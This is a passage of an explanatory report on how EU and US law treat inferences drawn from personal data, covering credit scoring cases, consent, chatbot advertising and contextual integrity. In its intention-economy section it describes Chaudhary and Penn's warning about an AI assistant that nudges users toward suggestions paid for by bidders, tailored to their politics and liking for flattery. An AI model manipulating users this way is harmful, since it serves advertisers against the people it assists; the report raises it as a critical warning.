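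Marina Kaljurand, a leading European Parliament lawmaker on the proposal, said in March that the new definition would make the law less certain, while business groups welcomed it (Newman, 2026, *EU's draft digital rules on personal data create uncertainty, lawmaker says*). On 21 October the Council agreed its final negotiating position, which keeps the existing definition, adds standards for pseudonymisation, and allows some use of sensitive data for biometric verification and AI training with new safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

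Parliament has to settle its own position before the two can negotiate. *Digital Omnibus*, from the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks were on hold in early December 2026 because of disagreements within its largest group, the center-right EPP. The GDPR's definitions have therefore not changed. Even with the proposal dropped, pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone, because *EDPS v SRB* still applies.

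### How US law treats inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but some state laws explicitly cover inferences. California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, defines personal information to include inferences a business draws from other data "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile may reflect the person's preferences, characteristics, behavior, attitudes, intelligence or abilities, among other things. Californians therefore do not need a ruling like *Nowak* to establish that a "cruise likelihood" score is personal information.

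California's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that the California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information covers inferences a business makes itself as well as those it buys. This includes inferences based on public records, which the definition otherwise excludes. But an inference counts only if the business uses it to build a profile of the person, so a full postal code that a company works out only to deliver a parcel does not count.

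California also uses purpose to limit its rules on sensitive information. Consumers can tell a business to restrict its use of such information, but not if the business handles it without aiming to infer characteristics about them. A Californian pharmacy can deliver allergy medicine without triggering this right, but would trigger it by using the order to add the buyer to a list of allergy sufferers. In *Lindenapotheke*, the order was health data as soon as the customer placed it. California's approach avoids much of the EU's overbreadth, but consumers must rely on businesses to be honest about their purposes.

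The Oregon law that allowed Hazem Salem to obtain his Kroger profile includes "derived data" in its definition of personal data. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, goes further for health by covering health information that a company infers from other kinds of data, including by machine learning. The state's attorney general gives the example of a retailer that uses shoppers' purchases to assign them a pregnancy score, but says that buying toilet paper or deodorant would not ordinarily count as health data. The act generally requires consent to collect health data unless the data is needed for a product or service the consumer asked for, so a pharmacy would not need separate consent to fill an order.

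At the federal level, the main tool is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. The agency can therefore challenge the making, use or sale of an inference by showing that it hurts people, without deciding whose data the inference is.

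In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with InMarket, which collected location data through its own shopping apps and apps made by others. InMarket had sorted people into almost 2,000 advertising groups, such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had supplied location data to immigration agencies. The FTC accused the two companies of selling lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions or visited places of worship, and it treated selling sensitive inferences drawn from location data as an unfair practice in its own right. Both cases settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory, and the orders bind only the companies involved.

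Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chair in January 2025, supported action against selling location data without proper consent but rejected the separate charge about inferences. He argued that the law does not limit what conclusions a company may draw from data it obtained lawfully. Under the EU court's rulings, by contrast, a new conclusion about someone's health needs its own legal basis even if the company collected the underlying data lawfully. On Ferguson's view, federal law could protect a person who never agreed to share their location, but not one who agreed and was then labeled a heart patient based on that data.

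## What rights does a person have over an inference?

Suppose Marta applies for a loan and her bank turns her down. A credit agency she has never dealt with told the bank she had a 20% chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. Marta has always paid her bills. The agency's file lists an unpaid phone bill from the previous tenant of her apartment and leaves out the rent Marta has paid on time for ten years.

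EU law treats the score as Marta's personal data, so the GDPR gives her rights over it. But its drafters seem to have written most of those rights with collected data in mind, and some fit a score badly. Custers and Vrabec examined each right and found that all of them cover data an organization collects from a person or a third party, but many do not clearly cover data the organization infers.

| Right (GDPR article) | Inferred data, such as a score | Categories and profiles, such as "high-risk customer" |
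|---|---|---|
| Notice (12–14) | Ambiguous | Partly |
| Access (15) | Partly | Partly |
| Rectification (16) | No | No |
| Erasure (17) | Yes | No |
| Restriction, or a pause in use (18) | Only during an objection | Only during an objection |
| Portability (20) | Probably not | No |
| Objection and automated decisions (21–22) | Yes | Yes |

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have little control over them. Since Custers and Vrabec published their analysis in early 2024, the EU Court of Justice has improved Marta's position on notice and explanations.

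### Learning that the score exists

Article 13 requires an organization that collects data from a person to tell the person, at that moment, what it will use the data for. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere and normally allows up to a month. The court ruled in a 2024 case about Hungarian Covid immunity certificates that Article 14 also covers data an organization generates itself, and it repeated this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Before the 2024 ruling, some scholars had concluded that no duty of notice applied to a score, because nobody supplied it to the agency and so neither article seemed to fit.

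The agency has to tell Marta that it holds credit scores on people like her, but the notice only has to name the category of data, not her score. Article 14 also contains exceptions, for example where informing people would take disproportionate effort. An agency with millions of files might argue that a page on its website is enough.

The right of access is more useful, because Marta can use it to ask for the data itself. The GDPR's explanatory text says that patients can see their doctors' diagnoses and assessments, so the right extends to conclusions. Marta can obtain the score, the records used to calculate it and the names of the organizations that received it. She cannot see the other borrowers' records that were used to train the model.

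### Correcting a forecast

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and the right to have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.

The phone bill is easy to dispute because Marta can use her lease to show that someone else owed the money. Similarly, under *Nowak*, the case about exam scripts, a candidate cannot use the right of rectification to change wrong answers after the exam, but can use it if the examiners have mixed up two candidates' scripts. *Data subject rights in the era of AI* (Silva Gomes, 2025) cites an adviser to the court who considered that people may have to produce reasonable evidence of a mistake but do not have to show that it harmed them.

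Suppose that without the bill the agency's model gives Marta a 14% chance of defaulting, and she still thinks this is wrong. A forecast about one person is neither true nor false when the agency makes it. Whether Marta repays the loan does not settle the matter either, because about 86 of every 100 people with that score should repay and the other 14 should default. Custers and Vrabec make the same point about a 75% chance of developing cancer within five years, which the person cannot check even after the five years are over. For other inferences, such as a person's taste in music, the person may say that the inference is factually wrong while the company says it is statistically right. The GDPR does not specify whose view prevails.

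The score is a prediction that about 14 in 100 people who receive it will default. If only 7 in 100 do, the agency's scores at that level are too high. Marta cannot check this without other people's records, but a regulator could.

Even a score that passes this test may not be the only correct one. Suppose that 1,000 people have files like Marta's and 140 of them default. Marta is one of 400 people in this group who have paid their rent on time for ten years, and only 20 of those 400 default. An agency that ignores rent will give Marta a 14% chance of defaulting, and one that includes it will give her 5%. Both figures are accurate for the groups they describe, but the second uses more information about her.

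Marta's better argument is therefore that her file is incomplete. Silva Gomes argues that the right to have data completed covers data that are correct but misleading, such as a file that records a lawsuit over a debt but not the finding that someone else owed it. This right is weak because the organization decides, at least at first, which facts matter for its purpose. Custers and Vrabec add that organizations usually store a person's statement apart from the data their models use, and that Article 16 does not require them to use it in later analyses. A note about Marta's rent would then leave her score unchanged.

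Custers and Vrabec's "no" for rectification seems too strong when the data behind a score contain mistakes. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for their purpose, and its explanatory text says organizations that profile people should correct factors that cause inaccuracies. If the agency deleted the phone bill but kept the 20%, that figure would be wrong by the agency's own method. The sensible reading is that the agency must correct the inputs and rerun the model, although Marta cannot choose the result or change the model.

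### Deleting, moving and objecting

Under Article 17, people can have their data erased in certain cases, such as when an organization no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully. Custers and Vrabec conclude that this right covers inferences but expect it to work poorly. The agency can claim a stronger interest in a score than in an address, because its own model produced the score. If it has sent the score to banks, it generally has to tell them about the erasure, but they might not delete their copies.

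Software may also recreate deleted data. Custers and Vrabec describe a town that deletes a record by hand, but the nightly update from a central database restores it. If the agency erased Marta's score but kept the file used to calculate it, she would be protected only until her next loan application.

Article 20 lets people take data they have "provided" to another company in a usable format. Regulators read this to include observed data, such as the raw readings from a smart electricity meter, but not a profile computed from them. Ratings that users earn on Airbnb fall in between. The right applies only when an organization relies on consent or a contract, so it probably does not reach Marta's agency. She could still use it to take her record of rent payments from her bank to a lender that considers them, but a customer with an excellent score could not use it to transfer that score.

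Article 21 lets people object when an organization relies on the public interest or its own legitimate interests to process their data. The right is absolute for direct marketing, so Marta can stop a company from using the score to advertise expensive loans to her. The agency may keep using the score for lending decisions if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh hers, and it will say that lenders need to know about risk. But she can use Article 18 to make it suspend use of the score while it considers her objection.

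The right to object may soon matter more. In October 2026, the EU's governments agreed that companies should be able to train AI on personal data when they have a legitimate interest, and that people should have a right to object (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). As in Ana's case, though, removing one person's data from training would rarely change what the model infers about them.

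### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It works as a ban, so people do not have to invoke it. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

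In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also told the court that it had already erased the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

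The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

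Marta's bank clearly draws strongly on the score, because it refuses everyone above a fixed limit. A bank probably doesn't draw strongly on the score if its staff read every application and often overrule it. A bank that overrules a third of failing scores would be a hard case, because the court did not set a threshold. Lenders now have a reason to have an employee make the final decision, but an employee who merely approves what the computer suggests should not make a difference, since the court looked at what happened in practice.

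The ruling did not outlaw credit scores. National law can authorize them, although the German court doubted that Germany's existing law did, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. Whichever exception applies, Marta must be able to have a person review the decision, give her view and contest the outcome. These rights may help her more than rectification, because she can use them without proving the forecast wrong. She can accept that 14% of people with files like hers default and still argue that the bank should lend to her. Custers and Vrabec point out that such a challenge does little for the other people a biased model will score.

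The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would weaken this protection. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labor, criticizes the Commission for wanting to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to EDRi, the governments' first compromise text left out the change to Article 22. The existing article remains in force while negotiations continue.

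### Explaining a score without revealing the formula

When Article 22 applies, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

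An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that CK could check her own. The Court of Justice instead ruled that people have a right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles that the organization actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

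Marta's agency might tell her that her estimated risk would have been 14% without the unpaid phone bill. She would find this more useful than a page of algebra, because she knows the bill is not hers. But this kind of explanation does not show whether the model is accurate for people like her. The agency would also choose which changes to mention, and might leave out a factor that would embarrass it.

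Agencies have a real reason to keep their models secret. If a score is a weighted sum of ten factors plus a constant, eleven people who compared their factors and exact scores could usually work out all the weights by solving eleven equations, and a competitor with the same data could too. Companies can reduce this risk by giving rounded scores or general descriptions, and Custers and Vrabec recommend generalizing the information for this reason.

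The court ruled that an organization cannot refuse to answer simply by calling something a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Marta may therefore never see the whole formula, but an independent authority or court can compare it with the explanation she received.

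### Is making an inference a way of collecting data?

Divyam Krishna (2025) proposes a more general solution in *Towards a Legal Reconceptualization of Algorithmic 'Inferences' as 'Collection' of Personal Data*. Krishna accepts that inferring and collecting data are computationally different but argues that the law must treat them as equivalent. An organization would then have to justify inferring a fact just as it must justify collecting one. The intuition is good, since a store that infers that a customer is pregnant learns the same thing as one that asks her, and a law that restricts only asking is easy to avoid.

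Treating analysis as collection would add little to data minimization, one of the duties Krishna emphasizes. The GDPR already limits personal data to what is necessary for the purposes for which an organization "processes" them, and processing includes analysis as well as collection. Krishna relies on *Schrems v Meta* (2024), in which the Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not target advertising using all the personal data it had obtained, with no limits on time or type of data. That ruling covers analyzing data, so it does not depend on treating analysis as collection.

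The notice a person is owed depends on which kind of collection an inference is. If it resembles obtaining data from a third party, Article 14 applies, as the court has already decided. If it resembles collecting data from Marta herself, Article 13 would require the agency to inform her when it calculates the score, and the agency could not rely on the exception for disproportionate effort. Taken literally, that rule would also require a shop to give notice when it worked out a customer's age from a date of birth the customer had just supplied.

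The proposal to count inference as data collection would matter most for the rule that organizations must collect data for specified purposes and not use them later in incompatible ways. A company with years of shopping records can now argue that calculating a credit score from them is a compatible new use. Under the proposal, it would have to specify a purpose for the score itself before calculating it.

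Calling an inference "collected" would not help Marta correct a forecast, because nobody can verify the forecast. It would not make a score portable either, since she still would not have provided it. *The Concept of Generated Personal Data* instead treats such data as a separate category and considers rules on how organizations may generate them. This seems a better fit, because the important questions about a score, such as how often the method is wrong and which factors it uses, do not arise for a recorded fact such as a date of birth.

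### How the rights work in practice

CK's case shows how slowly these rights can work. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the score, and the company went to court. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR by neither explaining the score nor adequately justifying its refusal. That ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, rejected CK's request because it held that the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling. More than five years after the 2019 ruling, the Court of Justice settled the legal questions and sent the case back to Vienna.

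Another Austrian case arose after the postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences from social and demographic data. The data protection authority fined it €18 million in 2019, partly over these profiles, but a court annulled the fine the next year on procedural grounds. One man sued for €1,000 because his profile linked him to a party he found offensive. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. The person must show actual damage, although it does not have to be serious. Marta could point to a refused loan, but someone who merely dislikes a company's inference may find damage harder to prove.

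In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining why its software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit ratings. A failure to explain a decision is easier to prove than an error in a forecast.

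## Can a person consent to inferences that do not exist yet?

Marta learned about her credit score only after a lender had turned her down because of it. Consent, by contrast, lets people refuse before an organization uses their data. Credit agencies seldom ask for it, but social networks, chatbots and loyalty programs often do. The GDPR requires consent to be informed, specific, freely given and open to withdrawal. Inferences make these requirements harder to meet, because an organization may not think of an inference until years after it collected the data.

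### Agreeing to an unknown conclusion

Facebook introduced its like button in 2009. Someone who liked a band in 2010 knew that friends could see the like. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel did not publish their work on predicting sexual orientation and politics from likes until 2013, so a privacy notice in 2010 could hardly have explained how much likes reveal.

Barocas and Nissenbaum make this objection in the same 2014 article that describes the "tyranny of the minority". Companies keep large datasets partly in the hope of finding unexpected patterns, which they cannot describe in advance. Longer notices would not help much, because a notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, and a complete one is too complicated for most people to follow.

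People give informed consent to conclusions they do not yet know. A patient who agrees to a cholesterol test does not know the result, but does know what the test measures and what the doctor will do with the result. Similarly, a shopper could agree to let her supermarket estimate whether she has diabetes and send her coupons based on the estimate. Agreeing to the collection of her purchase records would not be informed consent to whatever the store might one day work out from them. Consent can therefore cover a future inference if the organization says what it will try to find out and why.

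Even if Ana knows that stores analyze purchases, she can knowingly accept the risk only if she has a rough idea of what the store could discover. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people struggle to predict what an LLM can infer from their own writing.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to tell users why they are seeing an ad. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) point out that this explanation may come after a company has used the data, whereas the GDPR requires the company to inform people when it obtains the data. The explanation can reveal an inference, but it comes too late to inform the consent on which the inference relied.

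### What "personalization" permits

The GDPR's main protection against unforeseen uses is purpose limitation, the rule that an organization may not reuse data in ways incompatible with the purposes it stated. An organization that relies on consent generally has to ask again before using the data for something new. A store that had Ana's consent to use her purchase records for discounts would have to ask her again before using them to estimate whether she has diabetes.

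This protection depends on how narrowly the organization states its purpose. If the store collected the records "to personalize your offers", it could argue that the diabetes estimate serves that purpose, and so would an estimate of Ana's income or the state of her marriage. The Article 29 Working Party warned in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague, but companies still use similar ones.

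The June version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has one entry for using data to "personalise and customise your experience". Its examples include following an instruction to keep answers concise, remembering details from earlier chats, and giving users an age-appropriate experience, which can involve estimating their age. The entry lists eight kinds of data, including location and the content of chats. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user, its legitimate interests or a legal obligation, depending on the use, and does not rely on consent for any of this.

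When OpenAI prepared to show ads in Europe, it added separate entries for them to its policy. The August version makes consent the legal basis for personalized ads. A company can therefore divide a broad purpose into narrower ones when it has a reason to.

Regulators have also objected to permissions that cover too much. In November 2026 it emerged that Italy's data protection authority had fined Meta €805 million over Facebook's Android app, which searched users' photos to suggest ones they might post. Cookie Gate's *Meta’s €805M Fine Highlights Consent Failures Under ePrivacy* explains that one Android permission covered several functions, a general message about enabling "other functions" did not mention the suggestions, and the feature was on by default. *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority decided a single tap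 was not consent.

The case concerned access to photos, and other authorities and courts may disagree with the decision. But if permission to open a photo library does not cover suggesting photos from it, permission to record purchases can hardly cover estimating someone's health. The EU has taken a similar approach in draft guidelines for the largest platforms. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, these platforms would need specific, separate consent to combine a user's data from different services, including for training AI.

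### How chats choose advertisements

Chatbots now raise these questions for a great many people. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and extended them to Europe in late August, as Euronews had reported it would in *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan.

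OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the company chooses ads partly based on the "context and intent" of the current conversation, so it is openly inferring what users want. If personalization is on, it can also use past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI says it does not show conversations to advertisers and gives them only totals such as views and clicks. Advertisers, in turn, may tell OpenAI what a user has bought.

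Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, compared the main services on 6 December 2026.

| Service | What can influence the ads | What users can decide |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, where personalized ads are available | Current chat, general location, past chats, memories and reactions to ads | Personalization is on by default, and users can turn it off |
| ChatGPT in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland | Current chat, general location and a few other details | Users may opt in once OpenAI offers personalized ads there |
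| Meta AI, outside the EU, UK and South Korea | Typed and spoken chats, which shape ads on Facebook and Instagram | No way to opt out |
| Microsoft Copilot, without a Microsoft 365 subscription | Current chat and, with personalization, chat history, memories and other Microsoft data | Users can turn personalization off |
| Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity | No ads | No choice needed |

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's chats with its AI to choose which ads and posts they see. For example, a user who chats about hiking may then see ads for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). Meta notified users beforehand, but they cannot refuse, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). Under the GDPR, notifying people of something they cannot refuse is not a request for consent. Facebook users who never use Meta AI may be affected too. Naidu (2025)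 found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's privacy policy covers what others tell Meta AI about them.

Meta says it does not choose ads based on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive topics. OpenAI does not place ads next to chats about health or politics. These rules apply to a conversation's topic, but a company may be able to infer something sensitive from a conversation about something else, such as the request for a hotel refrigerator in the *InferPriv* experiment.

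Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask users in Europe before it starts using their wider activity to personalize ads. As the article describes it, OpenAI tells users what the data are for and where they come from, which is much more specific than "personalization", but does not list the conclusions it may draw. Where personalization is already available, users may be able to see the topics OpenAI has noted for choosing ads, and can delete them. This lets people check inferences after OpenAI has made them, though a topic label may leave out much of what a long chat history reveals.

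OpenAI does not ask for consent to infer intent from the current chat. It relies on its legitimate interests for ads based on that chat, which it calls generic. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that no regulator had ruled on this argument when the policy came out. A single chat can reveal a lot, so the difference between generic and personalized ads may matter less for someone who describes a divorce in one long conversation than for someone who asks about a mattress.

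### Consent or pay

Under the GDPR, consent is not freely given if people cannot refuse without detriment. This is a particular problem for services that people cannot easily replace, such as a social network that all their friends use. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the EU Court of Justice said that users who refuse must be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

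In November 2023 Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to accept personalized ads or pay for a monthly subscription. Meta could cite the court's reference to a fee, and defenders of such models argue that someone has to pay for the service. Critics reply that people who cannot afford the fee have no real choice.

In 2024 the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on large platforms that use the "consent or pay" model. The Board found that their behavioral advertising fell short of the GDPR's principles, according to Folks in *Pay, OK or a third way*. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* reports that the Board said fees should not be high enough to push people into consenting, and that people who refuse should not be shut out of the service. The Board also urged platforms that charge a fee to consider offering a free version without behavioral advertising, as Nordot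 reported. In October 2025 several EU privacy authorities wanted to ban the model, while most would have allowed it under certain conditions, according to Newman (2025) in *EU privacy watchdogs to pursue 'consent or pay' guidelines*.

The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalized but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta's two-way choice had broken this law and fined the company €200 million, as RTÉ reported. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the decision covered March to November 2024, after which Meta added a free option with less personalized ads. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced a revised version for January 2026.

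*Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations, argues that consent under the January version is still not free. Users have to choose between paying and seeing ads before they learn about the less personalized option, and those who pick that option get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC points out that having less data does not force Meta to add these breaks. Meta could answer that less personalized ads earn less, so it needs to show them differently to cover its costs. But the legal test is whether the alternative is equivalent, and a service with interruptions is worse in at least one respect.

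In Europe, ChatGPT lets users refuse personalization separately from refusing ads, two choices that Meta's first version combined. Users who refuse personalization keep the ordinary free service with generic ads. Those who want no ads can either pay or accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. Because users can refuse personalization without paying or losing features, agreeing to it is more clearly voluntary.

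Another EU case concerns whether users pay for a service by handing over their data. In November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina advised the court that a service is not "free" if people must provide personal data for commercial use, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). Her opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, companies could still offer services in exchange for data but could not advertise them as free. A subscriber knows the monthly price, but someone who provides data instead does not know what the company will infer from it, so even a voluntary choice may not be informed.

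### What withdrawal leaves behind

People may withdraw consent at any time, but this does not make earlier uses of their data unlawful. If Ana had joined the store's diabetes program and later withdrawn her consent, the store would have to stop using her data for the program and would normally have to delete that data. It would not have to recall the coupons it had already sent.

When users delete chats, OpenAI removes them from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them, or has already removed identifying details and separated the chats from the account for training. Removing data from a trained model is harder. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, since people may be able to extract some of the data. A developer can remove deleted records by training a new model without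 them, but doing so for every request would be very expensive. Faster methods adjust the existing model, but it is difficult to check that they have removed everything.

Even perfectly removing Ana's data from the model would not protect her from the store's diabetes flag, because one person's data barely affect the pattern behind it. She is better protected if withdrawing consent also stops the store from applying the model to her. The store must stop if it relies on her consent to apply the model. If it relies on legitimate interests instead, she would have to object, although a diabetes estimate is health data and would normally require explicit consent.

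### Agreeing to a process

Medical researchers also collect data for studies that nobody has designed yet. UK Biobank, for example, holds samples and health records from about 500,000 volunteers who agreed to health research in general. Under this approach, called broad consent, people agree to a field of research and to rules that researchers will follow, without approving each study.

The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) accept broad consent if researchers follow ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the missing detail. According to Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, naming "scientific research" as the field is not enough. Researchers should check whether each new project fits what participants agreed to and ask again if it does not. The guidelines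 also recommend keeping participants informed and having outsiders oversee the work. Alternatively, researchers can use what the guidelines call dynamic consent, asking for separate consent to each project once they know its purpose.

Broad consent shows that people can reasonably agree to uses nobody can yet describe, provided someone other than the researcher checks each new use. A company could add a similar check by naming a field, such as food preferences, and letting an independent committee reject inferences outside it. But medical research seldom leads to decisions about individual participants, whereas the store wants to treat Ana differently, so its committee would also have to judge that treatment.

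The research rules do not cover this kind of use. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that under the guidelines a drug company's clinical trial can count as scientific research, but a retailer's analysis of its sales data for marketing cannot. This distinction matters because the GDPR presumes that reusing data for genuine research is compatible with the original purpose. The Digital Omnibus proposal could weaken the distinction. BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) criticizes the proposal for defining research so broadly that companies could relabel commercial projects as research, and warns that AI developers could then reuse data without the usual limits.

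### Judging information by its setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from the norms of the setting in which people share information, not from their consent. These norms cover who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions for sharing it, of which consent is only one. For example, patients expect a doctor to send their test results to a specialist but not to an employer.

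Under this theory, the store's diabetes flag is troubling because it gives a retailer health information that people normally share with doctors and family. Ana's agreement to the recording of her purchases does not matter much. The theory is harder to apply where norms are still forming, as with chatbots, which the same person may use as a tutor, editor and confidant. It also needs some way to criticize norms that are widely accepted but unfair.

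Monteiro and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, used the theory to study how people react to inferences about themselves. They adapted the "general user model" of Shaikh and colleagues to ChatGPT histories. Their program extracted facts from a person's messages, used an LLM to draw conclusions the person had not stated, and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States each rated about 12 conclusions from their own history, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants chose half of the conclusions they rated, and the program chose the other half for being sensitive.

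On a five-point scale, participants averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for feeling upset, and about 4 for comfort with the inferences. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and average comfort was only 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

Their comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what.

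| Use of the inference | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers target ads | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

Many participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the other companies. One said of the platform that they had "consented and signed away that violation". But participants did not accept every conclusion the program drew from the text they had agreed to share. For instance, they objected when it treated a pasted job description or a class assignment as a fact about them.

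The study had only eighteen participants, so it cannot show how common these reactions are. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with at least one uncomfortable inference would run from about 55% to 91%. But they were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people who worry a lot about privacy may be less willing to upload their chat histories to a research tool. The study is better evidence about why people object. The gap between reactions to the platform and to advertisers is also fairly convincing, because the same people rated the same inferences for both. But each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so participants may have objected to advertisers having the inferences, to the use of the inferences for advertising, or to both. ChatGPT's ads fall between the cases the study asked about, because OpenAI makes the inference and chooses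 the ad itself without giving the inference to the advertiser.

### Consent with less force

The legal scholar Daniel Solove accepts that most consent to the use of data is partly a fiction, but he does not want to abolish consent. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposes that the law treat it as a weak license. A company would have to ask properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally toward them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Clicking "agree" would let the company do some things with a person's data but would not excuse a breach of these duties.

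This approach suits inferences because its duties apply to conclusions that nobody foresaw when the person agreed. OpenAI could reasonably show hiking boots to a ChatGPT user who had opted in to personalized ads and often asked about trails. It could not use the same consent to infer that a user was desperate for money and advertise expensive loans to them, even if the notice had mentioned "financial interests".

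The main objection to duties of loyalty and reasonableness is that courts and regulators would have to decide what is loyal or reasonable, and companies would not always know in advance. If those duties provide most of the protection, asking for consent may also seem pointless, but it would still let people refuse lawful and reasonable uses that they dislike. Someone who does not want their chats to influence any ads should not have to prove that the ads are harmful.

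## Is agreement still consent when it is steered or predicted?

Ana refused to join the store's diabetes program. A company that can predict people's answers can get around such a refusal in two ways. It can use its predictions to decide whom to ask, when, and in what words, so that more people say yes. Or it can act on the answer it expects without asking.

### The intention economy

In December 2024 Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, who study the ethics of AI at Cambridge, warned about steered agreement in *Beware the Intention Economy*. Websites already sell advertisers people's attention, now or at a later date. Chaudhary and Penn expect advertisers to start bidding for influence over what people are about to decide. In one of their examples, which appears in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), an AI assistant recalls that a user felt overworked and offers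 to book a film ticket the two had discussed. A bidder would have paid for the suggestion, and the assistant would phrase it to suit the user's age, politics, vocabulary and liking for flattery.

A University of Cambridge summary lists early signs that Chaudhary and Penn see of an intention economy. In 2023 OpenAI asked for data that express human intention, and in 2024 Apple gave app developers tools that help Siri predict what a user may do next. These signs are weak, because to help people, any assistant has to work out what they want. Chaudhary and Penn called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality" at the time. OpenAI has since begun to choose ChatGPT ads partly by the intent of a conversation, but it shows them below the answers. Chaudhary and Penn worry more about an assistant whose own advice serves the bidder.

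One objection in Conversable Economist is that none of this is fundamentally new, since Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described in 1957 how businesses and politicians manipulate people's wants. But Packard's advertisers could not hold a separate conversation with every customer, and researchers have now measured how much difference such conversations make.

### How much personal data add to persuasion

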